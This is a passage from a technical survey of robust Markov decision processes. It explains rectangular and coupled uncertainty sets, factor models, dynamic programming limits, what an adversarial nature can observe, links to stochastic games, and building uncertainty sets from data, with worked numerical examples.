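Next, suppose that the convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$ is not rectangular. Then some kernel $P'$ lies in its rectangular hull but not in the convex hull. A hyperplane separates $P'$ from the convex hull, so some linear function is lower at $P'$ than anywhere in the convex hull. This function is a sum of terms, one for each state. By simultaneous solvability, some kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ minimises all of these terms at once, so no kernel in the rectangular hull can have a lower total. This contradicts the choice of $P'$, so the convex hull is rectangular. The Bellman equation then follows from the earlier result for rectangular sets.

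Requiring a uniformly optimal policy, one that is optimal from every starting distribution, gives nearly the same result. With at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set admits such a policy for every reward function and discount factor exactly when it is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull must be sa-rectangular.

The argument for uniform optimality generalises the example with A and B. If a convex uncertainty set is not rectangular, there is a state where nature has to compromise on the transition probabilities when the start is random, but would choose different ones if the process were certain to start there. Grand-Clément constructs rewards for which a uniformly optimal policy would have to use every action in that state. Such a policy is optimal against given transition probabilities only if all the actions earn the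 same against them. This would have to hold for both of nature's choices, and the rewards rule that out.

Both theorems depend heavily on the requirement that the result hold for every reward function. The proofs use rewards that expose the conflict between states, whereas a modeller usually needs an answer for only one reward function. If a red ball wins on either try in the one-urn game, the Bellman equation gives the correct value of 0.19 even though the uncertainty set is only a diagonal. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that rectangular sets are "the only models of uncertainty that are tractable", but by tractable they mean solvable by dynamic programming for all rewards. Their conclusion does not rule out models that restrict the rewards or enlarge the state, or algorithms that do not use a Bellman equation.

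Dynamic programming has the same kind of limit when the agent has a prior over transition kernels instead of an uncertainty set. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown transition probabilities as random and score a policy by applying a risk measure to its random return. Among the risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return, they identify exactly which ones dynamic programming can handle.

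### Factor models

Transition probabilities in many states may depend on a few common causes. Factor models express this by building every row of the kernel from the same $m$ distributions over next states, the factors $w_1,\dots,w_m$:

$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i$$

The coefficients $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and nonnegative, and they sum to one for each state-action pair. Nature chooses only the factors. In a medical model, the factors could describe the unknown course of a disease in patients who respond to treatment and in those who do not. The coefficients would then be the known probabilities that a patient in a given state, on a given treatment, belongs to each group. Goh and coauthors used such a model to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

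Goyal and Grand-Clement point out that any uncertainty set fits the formula if each state-action pair has its own factor. The restriction is that nature must be able to choose each factor independently of the others. Sets with this property are called r-rectangular, where r is the number of factors, not the reward. They include all sa-rectangular sets, and also coupled sets such as the one in which all states share a single unknown row.

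These models are easy to solve if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The kernel then affects the agent only through the value of the next state, and nature's problem for a state-action pair splits up by factor:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_{sa}(i)\,\min_{w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s')$$

The minimisation on the right does not involve $s$ or $a$. In every state, nature chooses each factor so that it leads to next states of low value. The same choice of factors is therefore worst in every state, and nature never has to trade off one state against another.

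One can also add an extra state for each factor. From state $s$ under action $a$, the process moves to factor state $i$ with the known probability $u_{sa}(i)$, and from there to an ordinary state with the unknown probabilities $w_i$. Only the transitions out of the factor states are uncertain, and each factor state has its own row, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular. Its discount factor is $\sqrt\gamma$, because each period of the original problem now takes two steps.

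A reward that depends on the next state does not fit into this construction, because the factor state does not record the previous state. Such a reward can also make the worst-case transition probabilities differ between states. Suppose every move leads to a red state with probability $p$ and to a black one otherwise, where $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. In one starting state the agent earns 1 for moving to red, and in the other it earns 1 for moving to black. If a coin toss picks the start and only the first move counts, the agent's expected reward is 0.5 for any $p$. The worst case over the rectangular hull is 0.1, because the hull allows a different $p$ in each starting state.

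In an ordinary decision process, such rewards cause no difficulty, since each can be replaced by its expected value. In a factor model, that expected value depends on the unknown factors. Evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, as Grand-Clément proved with the help of ChatGPT. The proof uses cliques, groups of vertices in a graph that all have edges to one another. In each period, the process draws its next vertex from one unknown distribution and gives a reward of 1 unless an edge connects the new vertex to the previous one. Nature minimizes the return by spreading the probability evenly over a largest clique, because the process then gives a reward only if it draws the same vertex twice in a row. With a discount factor of 1/2 and no reward for the first move, the worst-case return is 1 divided by the size of the largest clique, and finding that size is NP-hard.

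Single-factor problems with such rewards can also require a policy that learns the fixed kernel. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees $-3.33$, while a simple policy that bases its later actions on one early observation guarantees $-2.66$.

Under the restriction on rewards, Goyal and Grand-Clement prove strong duality for r-rectangular sets and show that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. They also give an efficient version of value iteration. In two numerical examples, they derived the factors from an estimated kernel and compared the resulting robust policy with the policy for an s-rectangular set and with the policy optimal for the estimated kernel. The policy optimal for the estimated kernel could lose much of its return after small changes in the parameters. The factor-based policy improved the worst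 case and outperformed the s-rectangular policy both under the estimated kernel and in their empirical tests. They conclude that factor sets are less conservative.

Grand-Clément and colleagues later showed that the coupling cannot explain the advantage. When rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over an r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular hull, because nature can attain the worst rows of the hull with a single choice of factors. Goyal and Grand-Clément's rewards do not depend on the next state, so replacing the factor set with its hull in their experiments would not have changed any worst-case value. The advantage must therefore come from the size and shape of the sets they compared. The experiments support describing the uncertainty with a few factors, but they are not evidence against rectangular sets.

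The same equivalence holds for several extensions, including one in which the coefficients vary as well as the factors. Grand-Clément and colleagues say this "severely undermines" the case for such models, which were meant to be less conservative than those with rectangular sets. It also means that a modeller loses nothing by treating the states as unrelated if the reward does not depend on the next state and the unknown factors are independent.

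### Limits on the number of bad periods

Shie Mannor and colleagues instead proposed the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which nature follows the estimated kernel $\hat P$ except for at most $k$ deviations along any path. When it deviates, it may choose any transition probabilities from a rectangular set. These deviations are temporary, so nature no longer fixes one kernel permanently.

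A table of values by state is not enough to solve this problem, because the agent's prospects also depend on how many deviations are left. Adding that number to the state restores the Bellman equation. If $v_j(s)$ is the value of state $s$ with $j$ deviations left, then for $j\ge1$

$$v_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_j(s')\big],\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_{j-1}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

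and $v_0$ is the ordinary value under $\hat P$. In each period, nature decides whether to save a deviation or spend it. The method puts no restriction on the rewards, and the number of states grows only by a factor of $k+1$.

In the earlier example of the machine with the service option, suppose that the chance of a breakdown when the owner runs the machine rises from the estimated 0.1 to at most 0.15 in a bad period.

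| Bad periods left | Run | Service | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.20 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| No limit | 4.69 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

The owner should run the machine if at most two bad periods can still occur, but service it if the number is unlimited. The limit matters much less if each bad period is severe. If the chance of a breakdown in a bad period is 0.3, running is worth only 4.32 when even one bad period is possible, and the owner always services the machine. The owner does so even if the bad period never occurs, because nature can save it for the first time the owner runs the machine.

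Grand-Clément stresses that the model requires the agent to know how many deviations have already happened, which is demanding. An owner who sees the machine survive a period cannot tell whether the chance of a breakdown was 0.1 or 0.15. A single transition reveals a deviation only if that transition was impossible under the estimated probabilities. The model therefore suits problems in which bad periods have some visible sign, such as a storm or a power failure.

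### Sets that leave few possible futures

In 2016, the same researchers generalised this approach to k-rectangular sets. They consider a process with a fixed number of periods, in which no state can occur twice on the same path. After each action, the agent learns the transition probabilities that nature chose in the current state. Because all of nature's choices must be consistent with a single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, each choice restricts the later ones.

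Nature's choices at states already visited can limit its joint choices for a group of states not yet visited. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for every such group, these past choices can leave at most $k$ different sets of joint choices. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices never affect which choices remain. If nature may deviate at most $K$ times, the remaining choices depend only on the number of deviations left, which ranges from 0 to $K$, so $k=K+1$.

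The agent can then treat the remaining menu $x$ as part of the state. Write $x_s$ for the choices that $x$ allows in state $s$, and $x'$ for the menu that is left once nature has chosen $P_s$ from it. The values satisfy

$$v(s,x)=\max_a\ \min_{P_s\in x_s}\ \sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+v(s',x')\big]$$

There are at most $k$ times as many states as before, and the rewards may again depend on the next state.

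If the urn's red share is exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.9, there are three possible menus for the second try: both shares if nature has not chosen yet, only 0.1 if it has chosen 0.1, and only 0.9 if it has chosen 0.9. The equation gives the correct winning chance of 0.91, compared with 0.19 for the rectangular hull. If the share can be any number from 0.1 to 0.9, each choice on the first try leaves a different menu for the second, so the set is not k-rectangular for any finite $k$, even though it has only one unknown parameter.

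Unions, intersections and products of k-rectangular sets are also k-rectangular for some finite $k$, but $k$ can grow quickly. For example, a union of ten s-rectangular sets, each representing one theory of the environment, can have up to 1,023 menus, because past choices may be compatible with any nonempty combination of the theories. The agent also needs to observe whole probability distributions, which is even less realistic than counting deviations. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the model to an infinite horizon, where a finite process must keep revisiting some states.

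These results do not contradict the theorem on dynamic programming, which concerns a Bellman equation over the original states for an agent that observes only states and actions. Both models let the agent observe more and use the extra information to enlarge the state.

### Searching for a policy directly

Without extra observations or a restriction on the rewards, one can still treat the maximin problem as a general optimisation problem. A subgradient method starts from a stationary policy, finds its worst kernel, shifts the policy's action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises the return under that kernel, and repeats. The method does not need a rectangular set because it does not use a Bellman equation for the maximin value.

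The first obstacle is finding the worst kernel, which is NP-hard in general. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) mentions an earlier method that finds it exactly for coupled sets, although the method requires a lot of computation. Some coupled sets may be easier. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* considers sets with one error budget for the whole kernel, like the ball in the ten-stage example. It shows that the general hardness result does not apply to them, because the known reductions need sets with a special structure, such as one that encodes the arrows of a graph, which a ball around an estimate lacks. It also uses a dual form of the problem to derive algorithms for evaluating a policy.

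Even an agent that could always find the worst kernel might end up with a poor policy, because a policy can be strictly better than all similar policies and still not be the best. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen with only two kernels in the set. The result contradicts several earlier papers, which claimed that subgradient methods reach a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps for any compact set. The dual-formulation paper, for example, cites a bound on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps for an error of $\epsilon$. Such bounds rely on subgradient dominance, which ensures that a policy far from the optimum always has a clear direction of improvement.

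For example, suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a door, but only one door leads to an exit, and the agent does not know which. In each room, it can give up and get nothing, or go through the door. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 2. Going through the wrong door gives a reward of $-3$ and takes the agent to the other room, where it faces the same choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going through the door earns 2 from the room with the exit and $-3+0.9\times2=-1.2$ from the other room, which averages 0.4 wherever the exit is. Always giving up earns 0.

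If the agent instead goes with probability $t$ in both rooms, its expected return is

$$\tfrac12\big(2t-3t+1.8\,t^2\big)$$

which is negative for every $t$ between 0 and 0.56. Raising the probability by a small amount in only one room is worse still if the exit is in the other. An agent that starts by always giving up and improves its policy in small steps will therefore stay close to giving up. Going pays only if the agent also goes on from the next room, and a small step does not change both decisions enough.

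Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which is enough for subgradient dominance to hold. The first is that every policy has only one worst kernel. The second is that every policy has a robust action-value function, meaning a consistent table of worst-case values for the state-action pairs. The first condition tends to fail where coupling is most useful to the agent, because a good hedge often removes the differences between kernels that nature could exploit. In the example with states A and B, the best policy earns 1/4 for every value of $p$, so all the kernels are equally bad for it. The subgradient method still works in that example because the return is linear in the policy when there is only one period. With several periods this is not guaranteed, and a modeller who uses the method on a coupled set should at least try several starting policies and compare their worst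 cases.

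## When nature chooses and what it can see

An uncertainty set does not specify when nature chooses or what nature knows about the agent at that point. Wang and colleagues complain that papers often adopt one set of assumptions about this without discussing the alternatives. With the same uncertainty set, the agent's guarantee can be close to the best possible return or zero, depending on these assumptions.

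### One switch under four rules

In the earlier process, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. A switch $p\in\{0,1\}$, which the agent cannot see, determines which action is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew a fixed $p$ would earn 4.74.

The table gives the best return that each of three kinds of agent can guarantee. In every case, nature knows the agent's policy but not how the agent's coin tosses will come out.

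| When nature sets the switch | Memory and coin tosses | Coin tosses only (stationary) | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before play starts | 4.29 | 2.37 | 3.84 |
| Once, after seeing the first action | 3.84 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| Afresh on each visit, before the action | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Afresh on each visit, after the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nature sets the switch once and in advance, tossing a coin on the first visit only is worth

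$$0.9\Big(\tfrac12+\frac{0.9^2}{1-0.9^2}\Big)=4.29$$

No policy can guarantee more, because any first try succeeds half the time on average across the two settings, and later tries can at best succeed every time.

If nature sees the first action before it sets the switch, it can make that try fail. The agent then knows where the switch is, and nature can no longer move it, so the agent loses only the first reward. If nature may reset the switch on every visit, past observations don't help the agent predict its position, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time. If nature also sees the result of each toss before it resets the switch, every try fails.

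An agent that never randomises gets nothing in the third row either, because nature can work out its next action from the policy. Hiding the action from nature therefore helps only an agent that randomises. Suilen and colleagues give a milder example, in which the agent chooses once between two actions and receives either 50 or 100. Nature chooses a number between 0.1 and 0.9, which is the probability of receiving 100 under one action and 50 under the other. If nature sees the action first, it chooses the end of the range that is worse for the agent, and the expected reward is 55. If nature has to choose first, its best choice is 0.5, which gives both actions an expected reward of 75. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 by tossing a coin, but a fixed action would again leave it with 55.

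If nature randomises, the agent's return can depend on how often it does so. If nature tosses a fair coin to set the switch before play starts, the agent still gets 4.29, since the switch stays where it lands and the first try reveals its position. If the coin resets the switch on each visit, the agent gets 2.37 whatever it does, because each try succeeds with probability one half. Grand-Clément generalises this second case, proving that when a new kernel is drawn independently in every period and the agent does not observe the draw, the agent's return depends only on the average kernel in each period. Planning is much harder when nature draws one kernel at the start and keeps it. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even with only two equally likely kernels.

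### Static and dynamic nature

Iyengar calls nature static if it must use the same transition probabilities every time the agent takes a given action in a given state, and dynamic if it may pick different ones each time. Nilim and El Ghaoui drew the same distinction independently. Iyengar's Bellman equation is for the dynamic model, but he thought the static model better matched many applications, in which the transition probabilities are fixed and the agent has merely estimated them with some error.

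He connected the two models by proving that, for an sa-rectangular set, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return in both. Under a stationary policy, the agent follows the same rule each time it visits a state. Therefore, once the agent has acted, only the current state and action matter for what follows, so nature faces an ordinary decision process and gains nothing from remembering earlier steps. Even when nature may choose again at every step, it can do no better than make the same choice each time a state and action recur.

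This result covers only stationary policies, and an agent with memory might still do better against a static nature. Write $V_{\text{dyn}}$ and $V_{\text{stat}}$ for the best guarantees of an agent with memory in the two models. Then

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ V_{\text{dyn}}\ \le\ V_{\text{stat}}\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \max_{\pi}\,R(\pi,P)$$

The first inequality holds because the agent can play its best stationary policy, against which a dynamic nature does no better than a static one. The second holds because a dynamic nature can imitate a static one, and the last because the agent does at least as well when it moves second. Strong duality makes the first and last quantities equal, so all four are equal. This holds for every compact sa-rectangular set, and for s-rectangular sets that are also convex, provided nature does not see the current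 action.

The switch's uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not convex, because it contains only $p=0$ and $p=1$. The four quantities are 2.37, 2.37, 4.29 and 4.74, so Iyengar's equality holds for stationary policies but not for an agent with memory. If $p can be any number from 0 to 1, the set is convex and a static nature can choose $p=1/2$. The agent then learns nothing useful from the outcome of a try, and all four quantities are 2.37.

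Iyengar remarked that stationary play is not optimal against a static nature, and that the agent should instead use a universal policy, a term from information theory. According to *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), the published version of his paper adds that computing the optimal policy for the static model is NP-hard, which was his reason for working with the dynamic model. Neither remark holds for the maximin problem if the set is sa-rectangular and its worst rows are easy to find. The chain of inequalities implies that the policy from the robust Bellman equation is then optimal against a static nature.

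The first remark does make sense for kernels other than the worst one. Take the sa-rectangular hull of the switch, in which each action leads either to the good state or to the bad state, independently of the other, and suppose nature fixes this permanently. In the worst case both actions are bad, so every policy guarantees 0 and all policies are maximin-optimal. But an agent that changes its action after a failure earns at least 3.84 whenever at least one action is good. If exactly one is good, an agent that tosses a coin on every visit earns only 2.37. Learning does not lower the worst-case return here and improves the return whenever exactly one action is good, which is a reason to break ties between maximin policies with care.

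### When the hull gives the exact answer

Grand-Clément extends the comparison to arbitrary compact sets by letting nature pick a kernel from $\mathcal P$ in every period with full knowledge of the past. The agent's best guarantee then depends on how much of the current period nature sees. If nature sees both the state and the action, the guarantee equals the one for the sa-rectangular hull of $\mathcal P$. If it sees the state but not yet the action, the guarantee equals the best that a stationary policy can achieve over the s-rectangular hull. In both cases some stationary policy is optimal.

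When the agent is in state $s$, only the kernel's rows for $s$ affect the next transition, and nature may pick a different kernel in the next period. Nature can therefore combine the worst rows for each state even if no single kernel in $\mathcal P$ contains them all.

The hull is therefore useful as more than a cautious approximation. In the one-urn game, if someone may swap the urn between tries for another with a red share between 0.1 and 0.9, the worst case falls from 0.75 to 0.19, which is the value for the hull. A modeller who expects the environment to drift within the set should plan with the hull. The earlier objection that the hull throws away guaranteed value applies when the unknown is constant.

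Planning against the more powerful nature is also computationally easier. Robust value iteration solves the problem for the hull when the worst rows are easy to compute. Finding the best policy with memory against a static nature is NP-hard in general, even when the set contains only two kernels.

If nature must choose before it sees the current state, the restriction has no effect for rectangular sets, since nature can prepare the worst rows for every state in advance, but for a coupled set it forces a compromise between states. Grand-Clément's first example has two states and no decisions, and it gives a reward of 1 whenever the process stays where it is. One kernel sends both states to the first state, another sends both to the second, and nature may use any mixture of them. If nature must keep one mixture throughout, the return is at least 4.99 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it may choose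 again each period, it alternates between the two kernels so that the process never stays in the same state, and the return is 0. Nature does not need to see the state to do this, because it knows where its last choice sent the process.

In general, nature does not know the agent's current state and has to act on a probability distribution over it. The agent can take advantage of this. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent plays a guessing game like the switch. From the second, it reaches the first a period later, but only if nature picks one particular kernel. Nature does not know at the start which state the agent is in, but it does one period later because the transitions are deterministic. The best policy therefore chooses the first action with probability 5/8 at the start and 1/2 afterwards.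 This guarantees 5/16, whereas the best stationary policy guarantees 3/10.

### Which combinations obey the robust Bellman equation

Wang and colleagues study when the robust Bellman equation gives the true maximin value as the information available to the agent and to nature varies. Each may use the whole history, the current state and time, or only the current state. Nature is called static if it uses only the current state. The table summarises their results for s-rectangular sets when nature does not see the current action. For a deterministic agent, the maximum in the equation is over single actions instead of mixtures.

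| The agent may use | Nature uses the whole history | Nature uses state and time | Nature uses the state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | holds | can fail if the agent is deterministic | can fail if the agent is deterministic or the set is not convex |
| State and time | holds | holds | can fail if the agent is deterministic or the set is not convex |
| The state only | holds | holds | holds |

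For sa-rectangular sets the equation holds in all nine combinations, whether or not the agent randomises and whether or not the set is convex.

The Bellman equation holds whenever nature has at least as much information as the agent, which explains much of the table. Nature knows the agent's policy. If it also sees everything the policy depends on, it knows the probabilities with which the agent is about to act and can choose the worst response to them. This keeps the agent's return at or below the Bellman value. The agent can always secure that value with the stationary policy from the equation, even against a nature that uses the whole history.

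An agent with more information than nature can sometimes learn something that nature cannot respond to. The switch with a fixed $p\in\{0,1\}$ is an example, and Wang and colleagues use a version of it in which the bad state gives a reward of −1 instead of 0. The Bellman value is 0, but an agent that learns from its first try gets 3.84 at a discount factor of 0.9.

Memory is not essential to this. In their example for an agent that uses only the state and the time, a process starts in a waiting state, from which it can move to a state worth 3 or to one worth nothing, and it never leaves either. Nature has fixed one of two kernels:

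| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1 | stays in the waiting state | half stays, half moves to the state worth 3 |
| Kernel 2 | half moves to the state worth 3, half to the worthless one | half stays, half moves to the worthless state |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the Bellman value of the waiting state is 1. A stationary agent guarantees this by taking the first action three quarters of the time. Suppose instead that the agent takes the first action in the first period, the second action in the next if it is still waiting, and the stationary mixture after that. Under kernel 2, the first action gives an even chance of reaching the state worth 3, so the return is $0.8\times1.5=1.2$. Under kernel 1, the agent is sure to be still waiting after one period. It then takes the second action, which is the right one for kernel 1, and its return is above 1.2. The agent needs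 no memory to do this, because it can still be waiting after one period only under kernel 1.

Deterministic agents produce further exceptions because they can find substitutes for randomizing. If nature keeps the switch fixed, an agent that alternates between the two actions succeeds on every other visit and guarantees 2.12, although the Bellman value for deterministic agents is 0. In a second example, play begins in a red or a blue room, each with probability one half, and then moves to the start. The agent always takes the first action if the room was red and the second if it was blue. If nature's choice can depend only on the state and the time, nature can move the switch at any time but cannot match it to the colour, so each try succeeds with probability one half. If its choice can also depend on the room, nature can reduce the agent's value to 0 again.

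If the agent may randomise, such hidden coins give it no advantage over a nature that knows the state and the time. Nature can average the agent's action probabilities over all the histories that lead to the current state and respond to that average, which is a mixture of actions that the Bellman equation allows. If the agent must be deterministic, the Bellman equation allows only single actions, so it usually excludes the average, which can mix different actions.

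### A policy for the case where the equation fails

The failure most relevant in practice occurs when an agent with memory faces a fixed kernel from a nonconvex set. Wang and colleagues propose that such an agent first explore and then exploit. It moves randomly until it reaches a chosen state, tries a chosen action there, and repeats this until it has enough observations of every state-action pair. It then estimates the kernel from these observations and follows the ordinary optimal policy for that estimate.

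They prove that this is asymptotically optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the agent explores for about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ periods, its shortfall from the best guarantee, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, goes to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the agent explores for about 100 periods out of an effective horizon of 10,000. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time under every kernel in the set. A machine that stays broken violates this assumption, and an agent that breaks it while exploring can lose all later reward.

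The policy does not use the uncertainty set, so it offers little protection against the worst case over short horizons. The constants are also large. For the switch, which has three states and two actions, the formula requires no observations of a state-action pair until the exploration phase lasts at least 1,536 periods, which corresponds to an effective horizon of more than two million. An agent that knows the set needs only one try. The theorem shows that learning can recover what the Bellman equation misses, but an agent with a small set of candidate kernels should use that set to decide what to test.

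### The same problem as a stochastic game

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In each state, the actions of two players with opposite interests together determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Satia and Lave noticed the resemblance to robust decision processes in 1973. The published abstract of Iyengar's paper states that these processes are equivalent to games of perfect information, in which the players take turns and each sees what the other has done.

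For an sa-rectangular set, the construction adds a state for every pair $(s,a)$. In an ordinary state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$ and the game moves to $(s,a)$ with no reward. There nature picks a row from $\mathcal P_{sa}$, the agent receives the expected reward, and chance draws the next ordinary state from that row. As with the extra states in factor models, the discount factor per move becomes $\sqrt\gamma$. Because rewards arrive one move late, they must be divided by $\sqrt\gamma$.

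A convex s-rectangular set corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. The states stay as they are, and in each one the agent picks an action while nature picks a bundle of rows, one for each action. With the switch, every visit to the start is a round of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both sides should toss a coin, which is why the agent's action has to be random here but not in a game with turns.

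The translation is not exact, because in a stochastic game each player can randomise, remember the past and observe the other's earlier moves. The agent in a robust decision process sees the next state but never the probabilities that produced it, and a static nature cannot react to the past. With discounted rewards, these differences do not matter for the two kinds of set just described, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. If nature's strategy mixes several bundles, their average has the same effect, and convexity ensures that the average is in the set. Without convexity, the game and the robust problem can have different values. If nature may toss a coin on every visit, it can in effect set the switch to $p=\tfrac12$, so the game is worth 2.37 to the agent, while the problem with a fixed switch is worth 4.29.

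The link lets researchers borrow older results, including some on the long-run average reward, which game theorists have studied since the late 1950s. If an sa-rectangular set is finite, known theorems about perfect-information games imply that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for the average reward too. Mertens and Neyman proved that simultaneous-move games with average rewards also have a value when their states and actions are finite. But the players may need the whole history, including each other's past moves, to get close to that value, so Grand-Clément points out that the result does not carry over directly to a nature that has to fix one kernel.

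### Choosing a nature for an application

Wang and colleagues suggest basing what nature may see on what the real environment could respond to. In their inventory example, a shop orders stock before it knows the day's demand. Demand may depend on conditions that the shop has estimated badly, but it does not react to the size of that day's order. An s-rectangular set models this. With an sa-rectangular set, nature could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, so the shop would prepare for a pattern that nothing in the market causes. They consider sa-rectangularity more natural for a self-driving car at a junction, since turning left and turning right lead to different roads with unrelated traffic.

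Whether nature should be allowed to choose again depends on how the environment changes. If the kernel is fixed but poorly measured, nature should choose only once. If demand varies from day to day in unknown ways, nature's choice should at least be able to depend on time. It should depend on the whole history when the environment reacts to the agent or the recorded state omits relevant information. Wang and colleagues mention a program that is trained to bid in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and then used in first-price ones. Its competitors may adjust to its past bids, so the environment no longer looks like a Markov process from the program's perspective.

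With rectangular sets, a modeller unsure about these points often doesn't need to settle them. The stationary policy from the robust Bellman equation keeps its guarantee even if nature uses the whole history, as long as each period's transition probabilities come from the menu for the current state. The policy therefore protects the agent even in a process that depends on its past, although every kernel in the set is Markov. If the kernel is fixed, the guarantee still holds, but the agent may miss gains from learning. For the switch, that is the difference between 2.37 and 4.29.

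## Learning a robust policy from data

The agent usually has only a record of past transitions from which to build the uncertainty set, and that record determines how large the set must be. How much data the agent needs depends on whether it can choose what to observe and whether nature keeps the same kernel while the agent learns.

### From counts to a set

Suppose the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ on $N$ occasions and counted how often each next state followed. Dividing these counts by $N$ gives an estimate $\hat p$ of the true row $p$ of transition probabilities. A common measure of the estimate's error is the L1 distance between $\hat p$ and $p$, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. A confidence region contains every row within some radius of $\hat p$, and the radius must be large enough that the region excludes $p$ with probability at most $\delta$.

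Both rows sum to one, so the probabilities that are too high exceed the true ones by the same total as the others fall short. Each total is half the L1 distance. If the distance is at least $\epsilon$, there is therefore some group of next states whose estimated probability is too high by $\epsilon/2$ or more. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, limits the chance of this to $e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$. With $S$ states there are $2^S-2$ groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the full one. Adding up their chances gives

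$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\ \le\ (2^S-2)\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the radius for one state-action pair. The robust guarantee needs all the regions to contain their true rows at once. With $A$ actions there are $SA$ pairs, so it is enough to allow each region a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$:

$$\epsilon_{sa}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{sa}}\,\ln\frac{SA\,(2^S-2)}{\delta}}$$

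With five states, two actions, 200 observations of each state-action pair and $\delta=0.05$, the radius for a single pair is 0.25. Covering all ten pairs raises it to 0.29, which lets nature move a probability of about 0.15 from some next states to others. The increase is small because the number of pairs appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the radius takes four times as many observations. With four or fewer observations of each pair, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the region contains every distribution over next states.

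The formula is simple but can be too cautious. In the earlier machine example with a service option, the owner should run the machine only if the upper limit on the breakdown chance is below about 0.119. If the estimate stays at 0.1, the formula requires about 5,100 logged operating periods to bring the upper limit that low with 95 per cent confidence, while the usual normal approximation requires about 950. Hoeffding's inequality does not allow for the frequency of a rare event varying less than the frequency of heads in coin tosses, so an owner who relies on it may service the machine for years longer than the evidence justifies.

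### One region for each row

The data arrive in one batch per state-action pair. If a modeller builds a region of plausible transition probabilities from each batch and allows every combination of rows from these regions, the resulting set is sa-rectangular, whether or not the errors are independent. The set's shape comes from this construction and is not evidence that the unknown probabilities are unrelated.

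If the unknown probabilities at different states are in fact related, estimating them separately can make the guarantee weaker than necessary. Suppose a drone has to cross ten locations, and the wind has the same unknown chance of blowing it off course at each one. In 200 trials at each location, it was blown off course 20 times. Ten separate intervals with a joint coverage of 95 per cent extend 0.12 in each direction from the estimate, while a single interval based on all 2,000 trials extends only 0.03. The guaranteed chance of crossing all ten locations without being blown off course is 0.08 with the separate intervals and 0.25 with the pooled one, compared with 0.35 when calculated directly from the observed frequency.

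This first loss comes from ignoring relevant data. The modeller can avoid it and keep rectangularity by using the pooled interval at every location. The second loss is the looseness of the rectangular hull. It does not arise here because a strong wind is bad everywhere, but pooling cannot remove it in problems where it does arise, such as the one-urn game.

Much of the recent theory instead fixes the radius $\sigma$ in advance, to represent how far the real system may differ from the training model, and uses the data only to locate the centre of the set. With more data, the estimated set approaches a ball of radius $\sigma$ around the nominal model rather than shrinking to a point. The sample complexity is the number of transitions the agent needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors, so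 they show how the need for data grows but cannot be used as sample sizes.

### With a simulator

In the easiest case, the agent has a simulator of the nominal model and can draw as many next states as it wants for any state-action pair. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw the same number of samples for every pair, estimate each row of transition probabilities, put a ball of radius $\sigma$ around each estimate, and run robust value iteration. The table gives the best rates for three measures of distance, with rewards between 0 and 1. Total variation is half the L1 distance. Chi-square is the sum of the squared differences from the nominal probabilities, each divided by the nominal probability. In the table, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability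 in the nominal model.

| Uncertainty set | Total number of samples | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
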